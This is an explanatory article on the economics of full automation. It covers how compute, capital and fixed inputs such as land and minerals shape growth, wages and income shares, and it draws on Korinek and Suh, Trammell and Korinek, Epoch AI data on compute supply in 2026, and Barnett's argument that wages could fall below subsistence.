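# Compute and other scarce inputs after labor is automated: what limits output and who receives the income

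## Factors of production and what full automation does to them

An economy produces output from labor, which workers supply, and from machines, buildings and land, which owners supply. The income from that output goes to them as wages, profits and rents. In rich countries labor has been the scarce input for roughly two centuries, which is a large part of why most people can live on a wage. Artificial intelligence and robotics could end that scarcity. If machines can do all the work that people do, labor will no longer limit output, which raises the questions of what will limit it instead and who will receive the income.

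Two papers supply most of the theory. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines take over one task after another until they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, issued the paper in March 2024, and the NBER record still lists no journal version. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the wider literature. It grew out of a longer guide for non-economists that Trammell and Korinek wrote under the same title in 2020. The NBER issued the review in October 2023, Trammell and Korinek revised it in September 2025, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published it in 2026.

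### The basic concepts

A factor of production is an input that earns income by helping to make output. In a bakery, the bakers, the ovens and the corner site are all factors.

The marginal product of a factor is the extra output from one more unit of it. If a fourth baker would add 50 loaves a day, a baker's marginal product is 50 loaves a day. Competition pushes the wage toward the value of those loaves, because a baker who earns less can move to a shop that offers more. Marginal product depends on what else the bakery has, so a fourth baker adds very little if three already queue for one oven.

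A factor share is the fraction of total income that goes to one input. If the bakery pays $60 of every $100 of income as wages, its labor share is 60 percent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure for the United States today.

The oven is a reproducible factor because people can make more ovens by investing some output. When ovens are expensive, people build more of them and the price falls. The corner site is a fixed factor. No investment can produce another one, so a high rent doesn't lead to new supply that would lower it.

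The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Left and right shoes, an example from Trammell and Korinek, have an elasticity of zero, because an extra left shoe is useless by itself. At the other extreme, buyers of perfect substitutes take whichever is cheaper. Between these extremes, when an input becomes 1 percent more plentiful relative to the rest, its relative price falls by 1/σ percent. With σ = 0.5, the price falls by 2 percent, so the input's owners receive a smaller share of income even though they sell more. With σ = 2, the price falls by only 0.5 percent and their share rises. Inputs are called gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

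Most evidence so far puts the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital below one, which means that capital does not easily replace labor. As Trammell observes in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a third hammer does little for someone with two hands. The essay cites a survey of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, in which the finding holds up well, at least for the United States. Because capital does not easily replace labor, two centuries of building machines have made workers more valuable and raised their wages.

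### From land to labor to machines

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) describes economic history as a succession of scarce inputs and gives one equation for each of three ages. In each equation, Y is output, A is the level of technology and F is the function that combines the inputs.

In the Malthusian age, output was Y = A·F(T, L), where A is technology, T is land and L is labor. Technology barely improved and land was fixed, but labor was reproducible. The population grew until one more worker produced just enough to keep one person alive, so wages settled at subsistence.

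In the industrial age, the production function became Y = A·F(K, L), where K is capital such as machines and factories. Capital could multiply much faster than people, so labor became the bottleneck, and its average return in advanced countries rose about twentyfold.

With AGI and capable robots, the equation becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for machines that do human work. Because L and M are added, employers care only about their sum, so nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Labor is reproducible again, through server farms and robot factories instead of births.

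The scheme is deliberately simple. The second equation omits land, although land did not disappear around 1800, and the third contains no fixed factor. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) does not take this literally and expects land, raw materials and perhaps energy to gain in relative value. But an economy in which everything except people can be built is a useful benchmark because it isolates the effect of automation.

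### The benchmark: everything but people can be built

Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks. Teaching an economics class, for example, involves preparing slides, decoding a student's question, and grading. The tasks are gross complements, so better slides cannot make up for unanswered questions. People can do every task, while capital can do a fraction Φ of them, which grows as technology improves. In those automated tasks, one unit of capital does the same work as one unit of labor.

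Suppose firms use capital for everything it can do and keep people for the rest. Each automated task then gets k = K/Φ units of capital, and each remaining task gets n = L/(1 − Φ) units of labor. Output is A times a kind of average of k and n. With r short for 1 − 1/σ,

Y = A·[Φ·k^r + (1 − Φ)·n^r]^(1/r).

As long as automated tasks are better supplied than human ones, labor is scarce and the wage exceeds the return on a unit of capital. Further automation spreads capital over more tasks and crowds the same workers into fewer. At first this raises wages, because plentiful capital takes over work that scarce labor was doing. Later the effect of crowding outweighs this gain, and wages fall.

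The two supplies become equal when Φ reaches (K/L)/(1 + K/L). Beyond that point there are more workers than the human-only tasks can use, so some of them work alongside machines on tasks that machines can do. Output simplifies to A(K + L), and labor and capital each earn A per unit. The threshold does not depend on σ, so labor loses its premium at the same point however poorly the tasks substitute for one another, and before automation is complete.

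Korinek and Suh illustrate this with K = 10, L = 1 and σ = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 10/11, or about 91 percent of tasks. With A = 1, their formula gives the following path.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | near 0 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 0.13 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 0.59 | 43% |
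| 91% and above | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage falls about 85 percent from its peak, back to exactly its level before any automation, in an economy eleven times as large. Capital's share of income ends at ten times labor's. The wage only rises while the first 80 percent of tasks are automated, and nearly all of its fall happens between 82 and 91 percent.

How far wages fall depends on the values assumed. In another case in the paper, with equal amounts of capital and labor and σ = 0.5, the threshold is one half, output only doubles, and the same formula gives a fall in wages of just under a third from their peak.

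More capital per worker also raises the threshold, so wages depend on how fast machines are built relative to the pace of automation. In one simulation, a burst of automation lowers wages, but a long tail of hard tasks remains, and around year nine enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again. Wages cannot recover this way in the long run if machines can eventually do everything, or if automation keeps outpacing the building of machines, even if some tasks always remain for people.

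### Growth without a labor bottleneck

Once output is A(K + L), diminishing returns no longer hold back investment. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine per worker adds less output than the last. Here each one adds A, and part of that can be invested in more machines. Growth settles at the rate (A − ρ − δ)/η, where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η measures how strongly people resist uneven consumption over time. Korinek and Suh set A = 0.5, ρ = 0.04, δ = 0.1 and η = 2, which gives growth of 0.36/2, or 18 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in their business-as-usual scenario. At 18 percent, output would double in a little under four years.

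The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. In a similar model, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. The 18 percent growth rate therefore mostly reflects the assumption that a machine produces half its own value annually. Lowering A to 0.3, with the other parameters unchanged, reduces growth to 8 percent. The 18 percent figure also implies that people save 56 percent of output, far more than in any rich country today. On the other hand, the calculation holds technology fixed. If A keeps rising, growth speeds up year after year.

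### A falling share is not a falling wage

Past the threshold, the labor share is L/(K + L). With one unit of labor, the share is 9 percent when there are ten units of capital, 1 percent when there are a hundred, and 0.1 percent when there are a thousand. At 18 percent growth, each tenfold increase takes about thirteen years. The labor share tends to zero even though the wage stays at A, because output keeps growing and all the growth goes to the owners of capital.

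The wage equals labor's share of output times output per worker, so it can rise while labor's share falls. In the table, the wage rises almost sevenfold while labor's share falls from 100 to 84 percent, and after that both fall.

The effect of full automation on wages is much less certain than its effect on labor's share of income. Wages stay flat only if machines are perfect substitutes for people and technology does not raise human productivity. Trammell and Korinek show that if the substitution is even slightly imperfect, a huge stock of capital makes labor more valuable, and wages rise quickly while labor's share still goes to zero. Wages can also fall if robots improve so fast that investors move capital out of the equipment people work with and into more robots, because each worker then produces less.

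They are also wary of the low wage at which Korinek and Suh's simulations end. In that calibration, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5. The model establishes that a collapse is possible, but its size is close to a guess, because other production functions fit today's data equally well and lead to a different wage once machines can do everything.

A nearer-term model by Korinek and colleagues shows how unevenly automation can affect incomes before it is complete. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the US labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent higher. Output is 32 percent higher, which roughly offsets the fall in labor's share, so total wages are about what they would have been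 without AI and nearly the entire gain goes to capital. The scenario leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten the wages of workers such as electricians.

Labor's share of income may not vanish even if machines can do all the work, because some goods include a human being as part of the product. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* raises this objection, noting that people who buy a concert ticket may want human performers even when a robot plays as well. Korinek and Suh similarly describe "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, which a society may choose to keep human. Enough of these jobs would keep labor scarce and wages rising, but they would slow growth. In a simulation where a planner holds automation back to make wages grow as fast as possible, the economy eventually forgoes almost all the output it could have had. The labor share would therefore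 fall to zero only if machines could do all the work and buyers didn't care who did it. Buyers seem likely not to care for most of what people now earn a living by making, from car parts to tax returns.

The 18 percent growth rate also depends on the assumption that machines can make every input they need. Korinek and Suh count compute, robots, power plants and factories as inputs that machines can make, but not land, space, minerals or sunlight. They also expect chips and chipmaking equipment to be bottlenecks in the short term, even though both can be built. This leaves open whether growth would be stopped by an input that takes too long to build or by one that nobody can build at all.

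## Deciding whether compute is fixed or only slow to build

Korinek and Suh classify compute as reproducible, even though they expect chips to be scarce for a while. The difference between reproducible and fixed inputs matters because the owner of any scarce input earns a lot while it is scarce, but only the owner of a fixed input can expect those earnings to last.

Whether an input counts as fixed depends partly on the time horizon. Korinek and Suh note that economists treated labor as fixed during the industrial age because raising a person takes so long, even though populations do grow. By the same logic, a chip factory that takes a few years to build is fixed over the next quarter but reproducible over the next decade. A reproducible input can also depend on a fixed one. Chips need certain rare earth minerals, and Korinek and Suh suggest that in the very long run matter or energy itself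 may be the scarce input. Calling compute reproducible therefore means only that investment can still add to it, possibly up to a limit.

Economists call a return above cost a quasi-rent if it lasts only until people have built more of the scarce input. In a shortage of bakery ovens, the owner of a spare oven would collect a quasi-rent until the oven makers caught up, while the landlord of a corner site could keep charging a high rent. The two incomes look the same during the shortage, so it is easy to mistake a quasi-rent for a permanent rent.

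### How a shortage of compute works itself out

In Korinek and Suh's benchmark economy without fixed factors, any machine can move to any task. In an extension of the model, they make each unit of capital specific to one kind of task. Economists call such capital "putty-clay", because investors can choose its form before they build it but not afterwards. If automation is gradual, this changes little, since investors can supply the right equipment for each task as it becomes automatable. But if many tasks become automatable at once, there is at first no compute to do them, so people go on doing them. In 2024, Korinek and Suh offered the rapid rise of large language models as a possible case.

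A small example shows what happens next. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple, although the paper assumes less than 1. Technology, A, is also 1. Half of all tasks use 8 units of old capital, a quarter have just become automatable, and a quarter still need people. There is 1 unit of labor. Output is then

Y = (old capital per task)^(1/2) × (compute or labor per newly automatable task)^(1/4) × (labor per human-only task)^(1/4).

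Old capital supplies 8 ÷ ½ = 16 units per task. Without compute, the single unit of labor covers the other half of the tasks at 2 units per task, so output is √16 × √2, or 5.66. Labor does half the tasks and earns half the output, 2.83. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Compute | Old capital | Output | Wage | Return on compute | Return on old capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 (first addition) | 0.35 |
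| 1 | 8 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.31 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 16 | 19.03 | 4.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

In the first phase, which lasts until compute reaches 1 unit, people and compute both perform the newly automatable tasks. They are interchangeable in these tasks, so they earn the same, and each addition of compute lowers the wage. It also raises the earnings of old capital, because more of the tasks that complement old capital get done. Compute starts out earning eight times as much as old capital, so all new investment goes into compute.

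The second phase begins at 1 unit of compute, when compute does all the new tasks and everyone works in the quarter of tasks that only people can do. More compute no longer competes with people at the margin. It makes their remaining work more valuable, so the wage climbs back to 2.83, while the return on compute falls from 2.00 to 0.71, which equals the return on old capital. In the third phase, compute is just another form of capital. Investors add to both compute and old capital together, wages rise further, and the return on all capital declines.

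The quasi-rent, the gap between the two returns, is 1.50 with 1 unit of compute and zero with 4. An economist who studied only the second row would find wages down 29 percent and compute earning four times as much as other capital. Both trends are about to reverse, so it would be a mistake to project either forward.

Between the first row and the third, however, output doubles while the wage only returns to its starting level, so labor's share falls from 50 to 25 percent and stays there. That part of the result depends on the simplification. With σ = 0.5 and the same quantities, the wage falls from 3.16 to 2.56 and then rises to 5.22, while compute's return falls from 3.16 to 2.56 and then to 0.33. Labor's share ends at 57 percent, down from 89. When tasks substitute poorly for one another, plentiful compute adds more to the value of the work that only people can do.

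Korinek and Suh acknowledge that the adjustment "may last long", and they model a single burst of automation. If a second batch of tasks becomes automatable before compute has caught up with the first batch, the initial phase starts over. A series of such bursts could keep wages low and the return on compute high for years, even though compute is reproducible throughout. As in the benchmark, wages do not recover if no human-only tasks remain.

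Besides compute, specific capital includes what Korinek and Suh call organizational capital, such as the work a firm puts into redesigning its processes around a new technology. So firms could have all the chips they want and still automate slowly.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

The two possibilities imply different things about what one should see in the market for compute.

| Evidence | If compute were fixed | If compute is only slow to build |
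|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Stays flat however much buyers offer | Grows after a delay |
| Rental price | Keeps rising as long as demand does | Rises, then falls toward cost |
| Chipmakers' margins | Stay high even as firms invest in capacity | Shrink as rivals add capacity |
| Power supply | Stops new data centers at any price | Delays them until plants and lines are ready |

Quantity is the most informative of the four. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, which could not happen if compute were fixed. Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge of buying. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation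 of chips, Rubin, enters the sales figures. Even a real slowdown would not show that compute was close to a fixed limit.

Raw computing power also understates how fast the useful supply is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute itself grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do about three-quarters more of this work than a year earlier. Better chip design can also relieve a shortage without a matching increase in factories. The manufacturer Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

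The bottlenecks inside the chip supply chain also seem slow to relieve rather than permanent. An advanced AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a process called advanced packaging joins them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of this packaging and memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. AI companies could in principle outbid makers of other products for more logic production. They had almost no slack in packaging or memory, but firms can expand the factories that produce both.

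Firms did expand chip packaging and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Packaging capacity at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, nearly a fivefold increase. The memory maker Micron estimates that the market for high-bandwidth memory grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. The memory figures are weaker evidence of expansion because higher prices can also raise revenue.

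Easing one bottleneck did not end the shortage, though. Epoch AI dates the main packaging bottleneck, the first of several phases of constraint, to late 2024 and early 2025, while its *AI Chip Components* lists logic, packaging and memory as all in tight supply since 2023. As soon as one part becomes easier to get, chipmakers can order more of the others, and the shortage shifts to those. Chip buyers experience this as one continuous shortage, which can last much longer than any single factory takes to build. Several years of scarcity are therefore not enough to show that compute is fixed.

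Rental prices are less consistent evidence. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reports that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its hourly rates for four models of Nvidia chip by 17 to 21 percent from October 1, 2026. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the price of Nvidia's B200 had risen over the week to $9.52 an hour, while that of the costlier B300 had fallen to $10.85. By contrast, The Information's undated *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply".

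Measures of rental prices are rough. For the older H100 chip in mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of transactions, at $2.74 an hour, with a median advertised price of $3.53. The advertised price was 29 percent higher, a gap larger than the Nebius increase. Even a large change in list prices could be weak evidence of what customers pay.

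Compute would look like a fixed factor if its price kept rising while the quantity stayed the same. Even a clear rise in prices would not be enough on its own, because prices and quantities can rise together when demand grows faster than supply. That is the most natural explanation for a market in which Nebius could charge more while sales were doubling every nine months.

Chips lose value quickly, so part of a high rental price covers that loss and is not a quasi-rent. Suppose investors want a net return of 6.5 percent a year. A $100 asset that loses 5 percent of its value annually must then earn $11.50 a year, while a $100 chip that loses 25 percent must earn $31.50, nearly three times as much, even if chips are not scarce.

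Chipmakers' margins are even harder to interpret. A memory maker or chip designer can capture the quasi-rent in its selling price, before the cloud company that rents out the chip earns anything. High margins may therefore reflect a shortage, but patents, software that customers find hard to leave, or a lack of competitors could produce the same margins without one. Margins caused by a shortage should narrow as capacity grows, although in an industry with one dominant firm they could stay wide even then.

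Power has not stopped the expansion either. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide electricity demand of AI compute at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state, and reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months. A large data center can overwhelm a local grid and may wait years for a connection. But total demand is nowhere near a limit set by the world's sunlight or fuel, so the obstacle for now is building power plants and lines.

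Money may limit the pace before any of these does. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that a faster build-out "would require dramatic economic changes". In June 2026 it projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, expansion depends on borrowing, reserves or new investors. If spending doubled each year from $1 trillion, it would reach $8 trillion in three years, so compute probably cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long unless chips become much cheaper or the economy much larger. Even if growth slowed for this reason, investment could still increase the supply of compute.

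Export controls can make a reproducible input behave like a fixed one for particular buyers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. If such rules work, Chinese firms face a shortage that they can do little to relieve by spending more, at least until domestic manufacturers catch up, while firms elsewhere double their compute purchases every nine months. High prices in one country may therefore reflect export controls, so judging whether compute itself is fixed requires looking at world supply.

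The evidence as a whole supports Korinek and Suh's classification. It is much less useful for predicting when the shortage will end, because demand may grow as fast as supply for some time.

### Why the speed of building matters for wages

A temporary shortage can still determine who gains from AI over several years. In the Anthropic Institute scenarios for 2030, Korinek and colleagues make the split between wages and capital income depend on how readily the economy adds capital. They measure this with a supply elasticity, ε, which is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rental rate on capital rises 1 percent above its level without AI. If ε is zero, the stock does not respond to AI, and if ε is infinite, investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return.

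AI makes production cheaper, and the gain must go to labor or capital. Capital starts with 40 percent of income and labor with 60, so each 1 percent rise in the rental rate of capital lowers wages by about two-thirds of a percent. In the paper's middle scenario, wages would end up about 5.5 percent higher than without AI if capital expanded freely. With ε = 3, the paper's usual value, the rental rate rises 4.6 percent and the wage gain shrinks to 1.9 percent.

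The effect is much larger in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues reran that scenario with four values of ε and left everything else unchanged. Output, wages and capital in the table are relative to an economy without AI.

| Elasticity of capital supply (ε) | Output | Average wage | Capital stock | Net return on capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21% | −9% | +34% | 10.3% | 41% |
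| 3 | +32% | +10% | +56% | 8.3% | 45% |
| 6 | +37% | +18% | +67% | 7.5% | 47% |
| Infinite | +43% | +30% | +82% | 6.5% | 49% |

The same AI, adopted just as widely, can lower the average wage by 9 percent or raise it by 30 percent, depending largely on the supply of capital. Labor's share of income varies much less between cases. It falls well below its starting point of 60 percent in all of them, mostly because of automation.

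Wages are most at risk when capital is scarce and automation saves little. In one such case, where ε = 1 and nearly all AI use replaces workers, AI raises output in 2030 by 7.2 percent but lowers total labor income by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI output. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take a transfer worth 84 percent of the gain in output.

The choice of ε = 3 is a judgment. Korinek and colleagues start from a value of about 6, implied by a study of how much wealth households hold at different rates of return, and halve it because household wealth takes decades to adjust. The number is therefore based on how savers behave, not on how fast TSMC can expand packaging or a utility can connect a data center. The supply of compute could be more or less responsive than it implies.

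The paper also treats all capital as one good, without separating out compute, as its authors acknowledge. In the earlier example, 1 unit of compute earns 2.00 and 8 units of old capital earn 0.50 each, for an average return of 0.67. With 4 units of compute, all capital earns 0.71. The average hardly changes, even though the return on compute falls by almost two-thirds and the wage rises 41 percent. A forecast based on the average return could miss both the shortage of compute and its end.

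## Working out growth, wages and income shares when an input is fixed

Investment can end a shortage of compute, but it cannot create more land, minerals or sunlight. Robots and server farms use all three, so an economy that keeps building machines could eventually run short of one. How much this matters depends on how easily other inputs can replace the fixed one, and on whether technology keeps improving. Depending on the assumptions, growth may stop or settle at 20 percent a year. The owners of the fixed input may receive 5 percent of all income or nearly all of it.

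### Constant technology

In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, M, which here stands for minerals or matter and not for machines. They assume the Cobb-Douglas case, σ = 1, between the fixed input and everything else. Once automation has ended the scarcity of labor, output is

Y = A·(K + L)^α·M^(1 − α).

Capital and labor together receive a share α of income, and the owners of the fixed input receive 1 − α, however large the economy becomes. With α = 0.9, doubling both machines and workers raises output by 87 percent instead of 100 percent, because each machine and worker has half as much of the fixed input to work with.

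Workers and machines are still interchangeable, so a unit of either earns the same amount, αA·(K + L)^(α − 1)·M^(1 − α). When α is 0.9, each tenfold increase in K + L lowers that amount by about a fifth. Investors keep adding machines until each one earns only enough to cover its wear, δ, and compensate them for waiting, ρ. Capital then stops growing, and the wage equals ρ + δ. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, this is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, compared with 0.5 without a fixed input.

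Neither α nor M affects this final wage. An input that receives 1 percent of income eventually pushes the wage as low as one that receives 30 percent. But α and M do determine how large the economy becomes first. Setting the wage formula equal to ρ + δ and solving gives

K + L = M·[αA/(ρ + δ)]^(1/(1 − α)).

In the calibration, capital and labor together start at 5.6 units. With M = 1, they stop growing at about 190 units if the fixed input's share is 20 percent, 118,000 if it is 10 percent, and 41 billion if it is 5 percent. When the share is small, growth would take so long to stop that the assumption of constant technology would probably fail long before then.

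In the benchmark, one way wages can rise is if capital keeps pace with automation and enough hard tasks remain for people. The fixed input also rules this out, because once capital stops growing, further automation eventually ends the scarcity of labor. Korinek and Suh simulate this with a 10 percent share for the fixed input and a constant rate of automation. Wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after about 25, even though some tasks never become automatable.

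Those two dates deserve little weight. The formulas above imply that labor would stay scarce for centuries if M = 1 and automation proceeds at 1 percent a year, the rate in the paper's business-as-usual scenario. A turning point within 25 years requires a much scarcer fixed input or much faster automation.

### Improving technology

Trammell and Korinek use the same kind of production function, call the fixed input land, and let technology grow. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent and land's share is 5 percent. Output rises by 1 percent and so, in time, does the capital that people build out of it. The extra capital raises output by another 0.95 percent, which pays for more capital and a further 0.90 percent, and so on. The rounds add up to 20 percent. In general,

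growth of output = growth of technology/(1 − α).

One sentence in their review swaps the two shares, but land's share in the equation is 1 − α. The table applies the equation to three land shares and also lists the wage, using Korinek and Suh's values for savers' behavior.

| Land's share (1 − α) | Capital and labor when growth stops, without progress | Long-run growth with 1% progress | Long-run wage with 1% progress |
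|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41 billion | 20% a year | 0.54 |
| 10% | 118,000 | 10% a year | 0.34 |
| 20% | 190 | 5% a year | 0.24 |

Capital receives roughly a third of income today, so by the same arithmetic 1 percent technological progress produces only about 1.5 percent growth. Automation multiplies the effect because investment can then expand nearly every input, rather than only the capital that earns a third of income.

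But growth may take a long time to reach these rates. Suppose people save a quarter of output, a tenth of capital wears out each year, and a unit of capital yields 0.5 units of output a year. Capital then grows by 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 2.5 percent a year. For 20 percent growth, each unit of capital would have to yield 1.2 units of output. Technological progress of 1 percent a year raises the yield by at most 1 percent a year, so reaching 1.2 takes more than 85 years. If households saved more than half of output, as in Korinek and Suh's benchmark, growth would start close to 20 percent.

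Fast growth does not keep wages rising in this model, because the wage still equals the return on a machine, which is constant in the long run. That return is higher than 0.14 only because savers in a growing economy require a higher return, equal to ρ + δ plus η times the growth rate. With a 5 percent land share, the wage stays at 0.54 while output doubles every three and a half years.

The analysis so far has assumed that progress helps people and machines equally. If it improves only capital, the effect on wages depends on how easily machines can substitute for people. Better machines raise the value of the work that people do differently, but they also compete with people for land. Trammell and Korinek show that wages rise only if α exceeds 1 − 1/σ, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. For wages to rise, σ must be below 20 if land's share of income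 is 5 percent, below 10 if it is 10 percent, and below 5 if it is 20 percent.

With a 10 percent land share, for example, a tenfold rise in output raises the wage by 29 percent if σ is 5, but lowers it by 12 percent if σ is 20 and by 23 percent if machines are perfect substitutes for people. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an early model that Trammell and Korinek follow, wages at first rise with the productivity of computers but can eventually fall as fast as computer prices. By contrast, Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) finds that output becomes linear in compute and labor, so additional machines do not make workers less productive.

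Nobody knows what σ will be once machines can do everything, but 20 is a very high value. At that value, making machines 1 percent more plentiful lowers their price relative to labor by only 0.05 percent. At today's small resource shares, this kind of progress would lower wages only if machines were nearly perfect replacements for people.

### A fixed input that is hard to replace

Under the Cobb-Douglas assumption, the fixed input's share of income never changes. Trammell and Korinek note that if the elasticity of substitution between the fixed input and everything else is below 1, the fixed input eventually limits output even under full automation. Its share of income then approaches 1 as the effective quantity of machinery grows.

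The function Y = 1/(0.9/X + 0.1/M) illustrates this for σ = 0.5, where X is the combined quantity of machines and workers and M is fixed at 1. The table compares it with functions for two other elasticities that start with the same output and shares.

| X | Output, σ = 0.5 | Fixed input's share | Output, σ = 1 | Fixed input's share | Output, σ = 2 | Fixed input's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
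| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 7.9 | 10% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 63 | 10% | 83 | 1% |

With σ = 0.5, output can never exceed 10, however many machines people build. As X increases a hundredfold, the wage falls from 0.90 to 0.25 and then to 0.008, while the rent on the fixed input rises from 0.10 to 8.4. With σ = 1, the same increase in X lowers the wage only to 0.57. Nearly all of the economy's income therefore goes to a fixed input only if other inputs are poor substitutes for it.

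Even then, the fixed input's share approaches one only if machines keep improving, so that the effective quantity of X grows even after investors stop adding to it. If technology stands still and investors require a return of 0.14, they stop building when X reaches about 16, and the fixed input's share stops at nearly two-thirds.

Technology could also make the fixed input more productive. Labor was the bottleneck of the industrial age, but output kept growing because technology raised labor productivity by about 2 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek point out that innovators tend to profit most from improving the scarcer input. If land or energy became the bottleneck, innovators would have the same incentive to economize on it. Its owners might then receive a large but stable share of income, as workers have, and growth would depend on how fast technology could raise the fixed input's productivity.

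### The evidence on natural resources

Trammell and Korinek consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2023) traces this share back to 1970 and finds no upward trend, although the world's population doubled. Fossil fuels account for much of the share and most of its fluctuations. Forethought puts mining at 1.2 percent of US GDP.

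Eden and Kuruc's measure covers underground energy and minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. It leaves out urban land, so the share of all fixed inputs is higher. It is unclear how much this omission matters after automation. Trammell argues in the essay with Patel that much of the value of urban property comes from being near other people, which may be of little use to robots.

A flat share also does not prove that σ = 1. Cobb-Douglas predicts a flat share, but an input that is hard to replace can have one too if technology keeps making it more productive, as happened with labor. The resource data fit both explanations, which imply very different outcomes if machines multiply faster than resource-saving technology improves.

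Physical supplies of energy and materials give less cause for concern, at least at present rates of growth. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. Rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the crust, so Trammell and Korinek expect no permanent shortage as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them.

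But rapid growth would use up a 5,000-fold margin much sooner. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would take about 430 years to match all the sunlight reaching the surface, compared with less than 50 at the 18 percent growth of Korinek and Suh's benchmark. Land use, waste heat or the cost of solar panels could become a problem well before then. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to rise toward 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, though they think it may stay low for a long time.

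### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett (2025) makes the most pessimistic case in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay published by Epoch AI. Barnett estimates that the chance of human wages falling below the cost of staying alive is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

The long-run argument starts from the same diminishing returns as Korinek and Suh's extension. As AI workers multiply on a fixed supply of land and energy, each additional worker adds less output. Technological progress can offset this for a time, but Barnett argues that it must eventually slow. Growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows enough, it no longer offsets the diminishing returns, and the output added by each additional worker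 falls.

In the Malthusian age, human subsistence set a floor under wages. For AI workers, the floor is the cost of the energy they need to run. If that is less than the cost of feeding a person, competition can push the human wage below subsistence. AI could also compete for the land that grows food. In the Cobb-Douglas model, land rent rises in proportion to output, so if output grows a hundredfold while the wage stays constant, a day's pay rents only a hundredth as much land. Unless farming came to need much less land, people could struggle to buy food even if their wages didn't fall.

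Even if machines are better at everything, comparative advantage could let people find work and gain from trade by specializing where their disadvantage is smallest. This is a common objection, but Barnett replies that it doesn't show their work would pay enough to live on. The reply seems right, since everyone in Korinek and Suh's model has a job even when the wage is 0.14.

The size of the crowding effect is a more serious difficulty. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell concludes that full automation reliably lowers wages only if doubling machines and workers together less than doubles output and machines are nearly perfect substitutes for people. In the comments, Barnett says the two analyses rest on almost the same conditions. They differ mainly in how likely those conditions seem. Trammell thinks the crowding effect is weak for now because natural resources receive so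 little of today's income.

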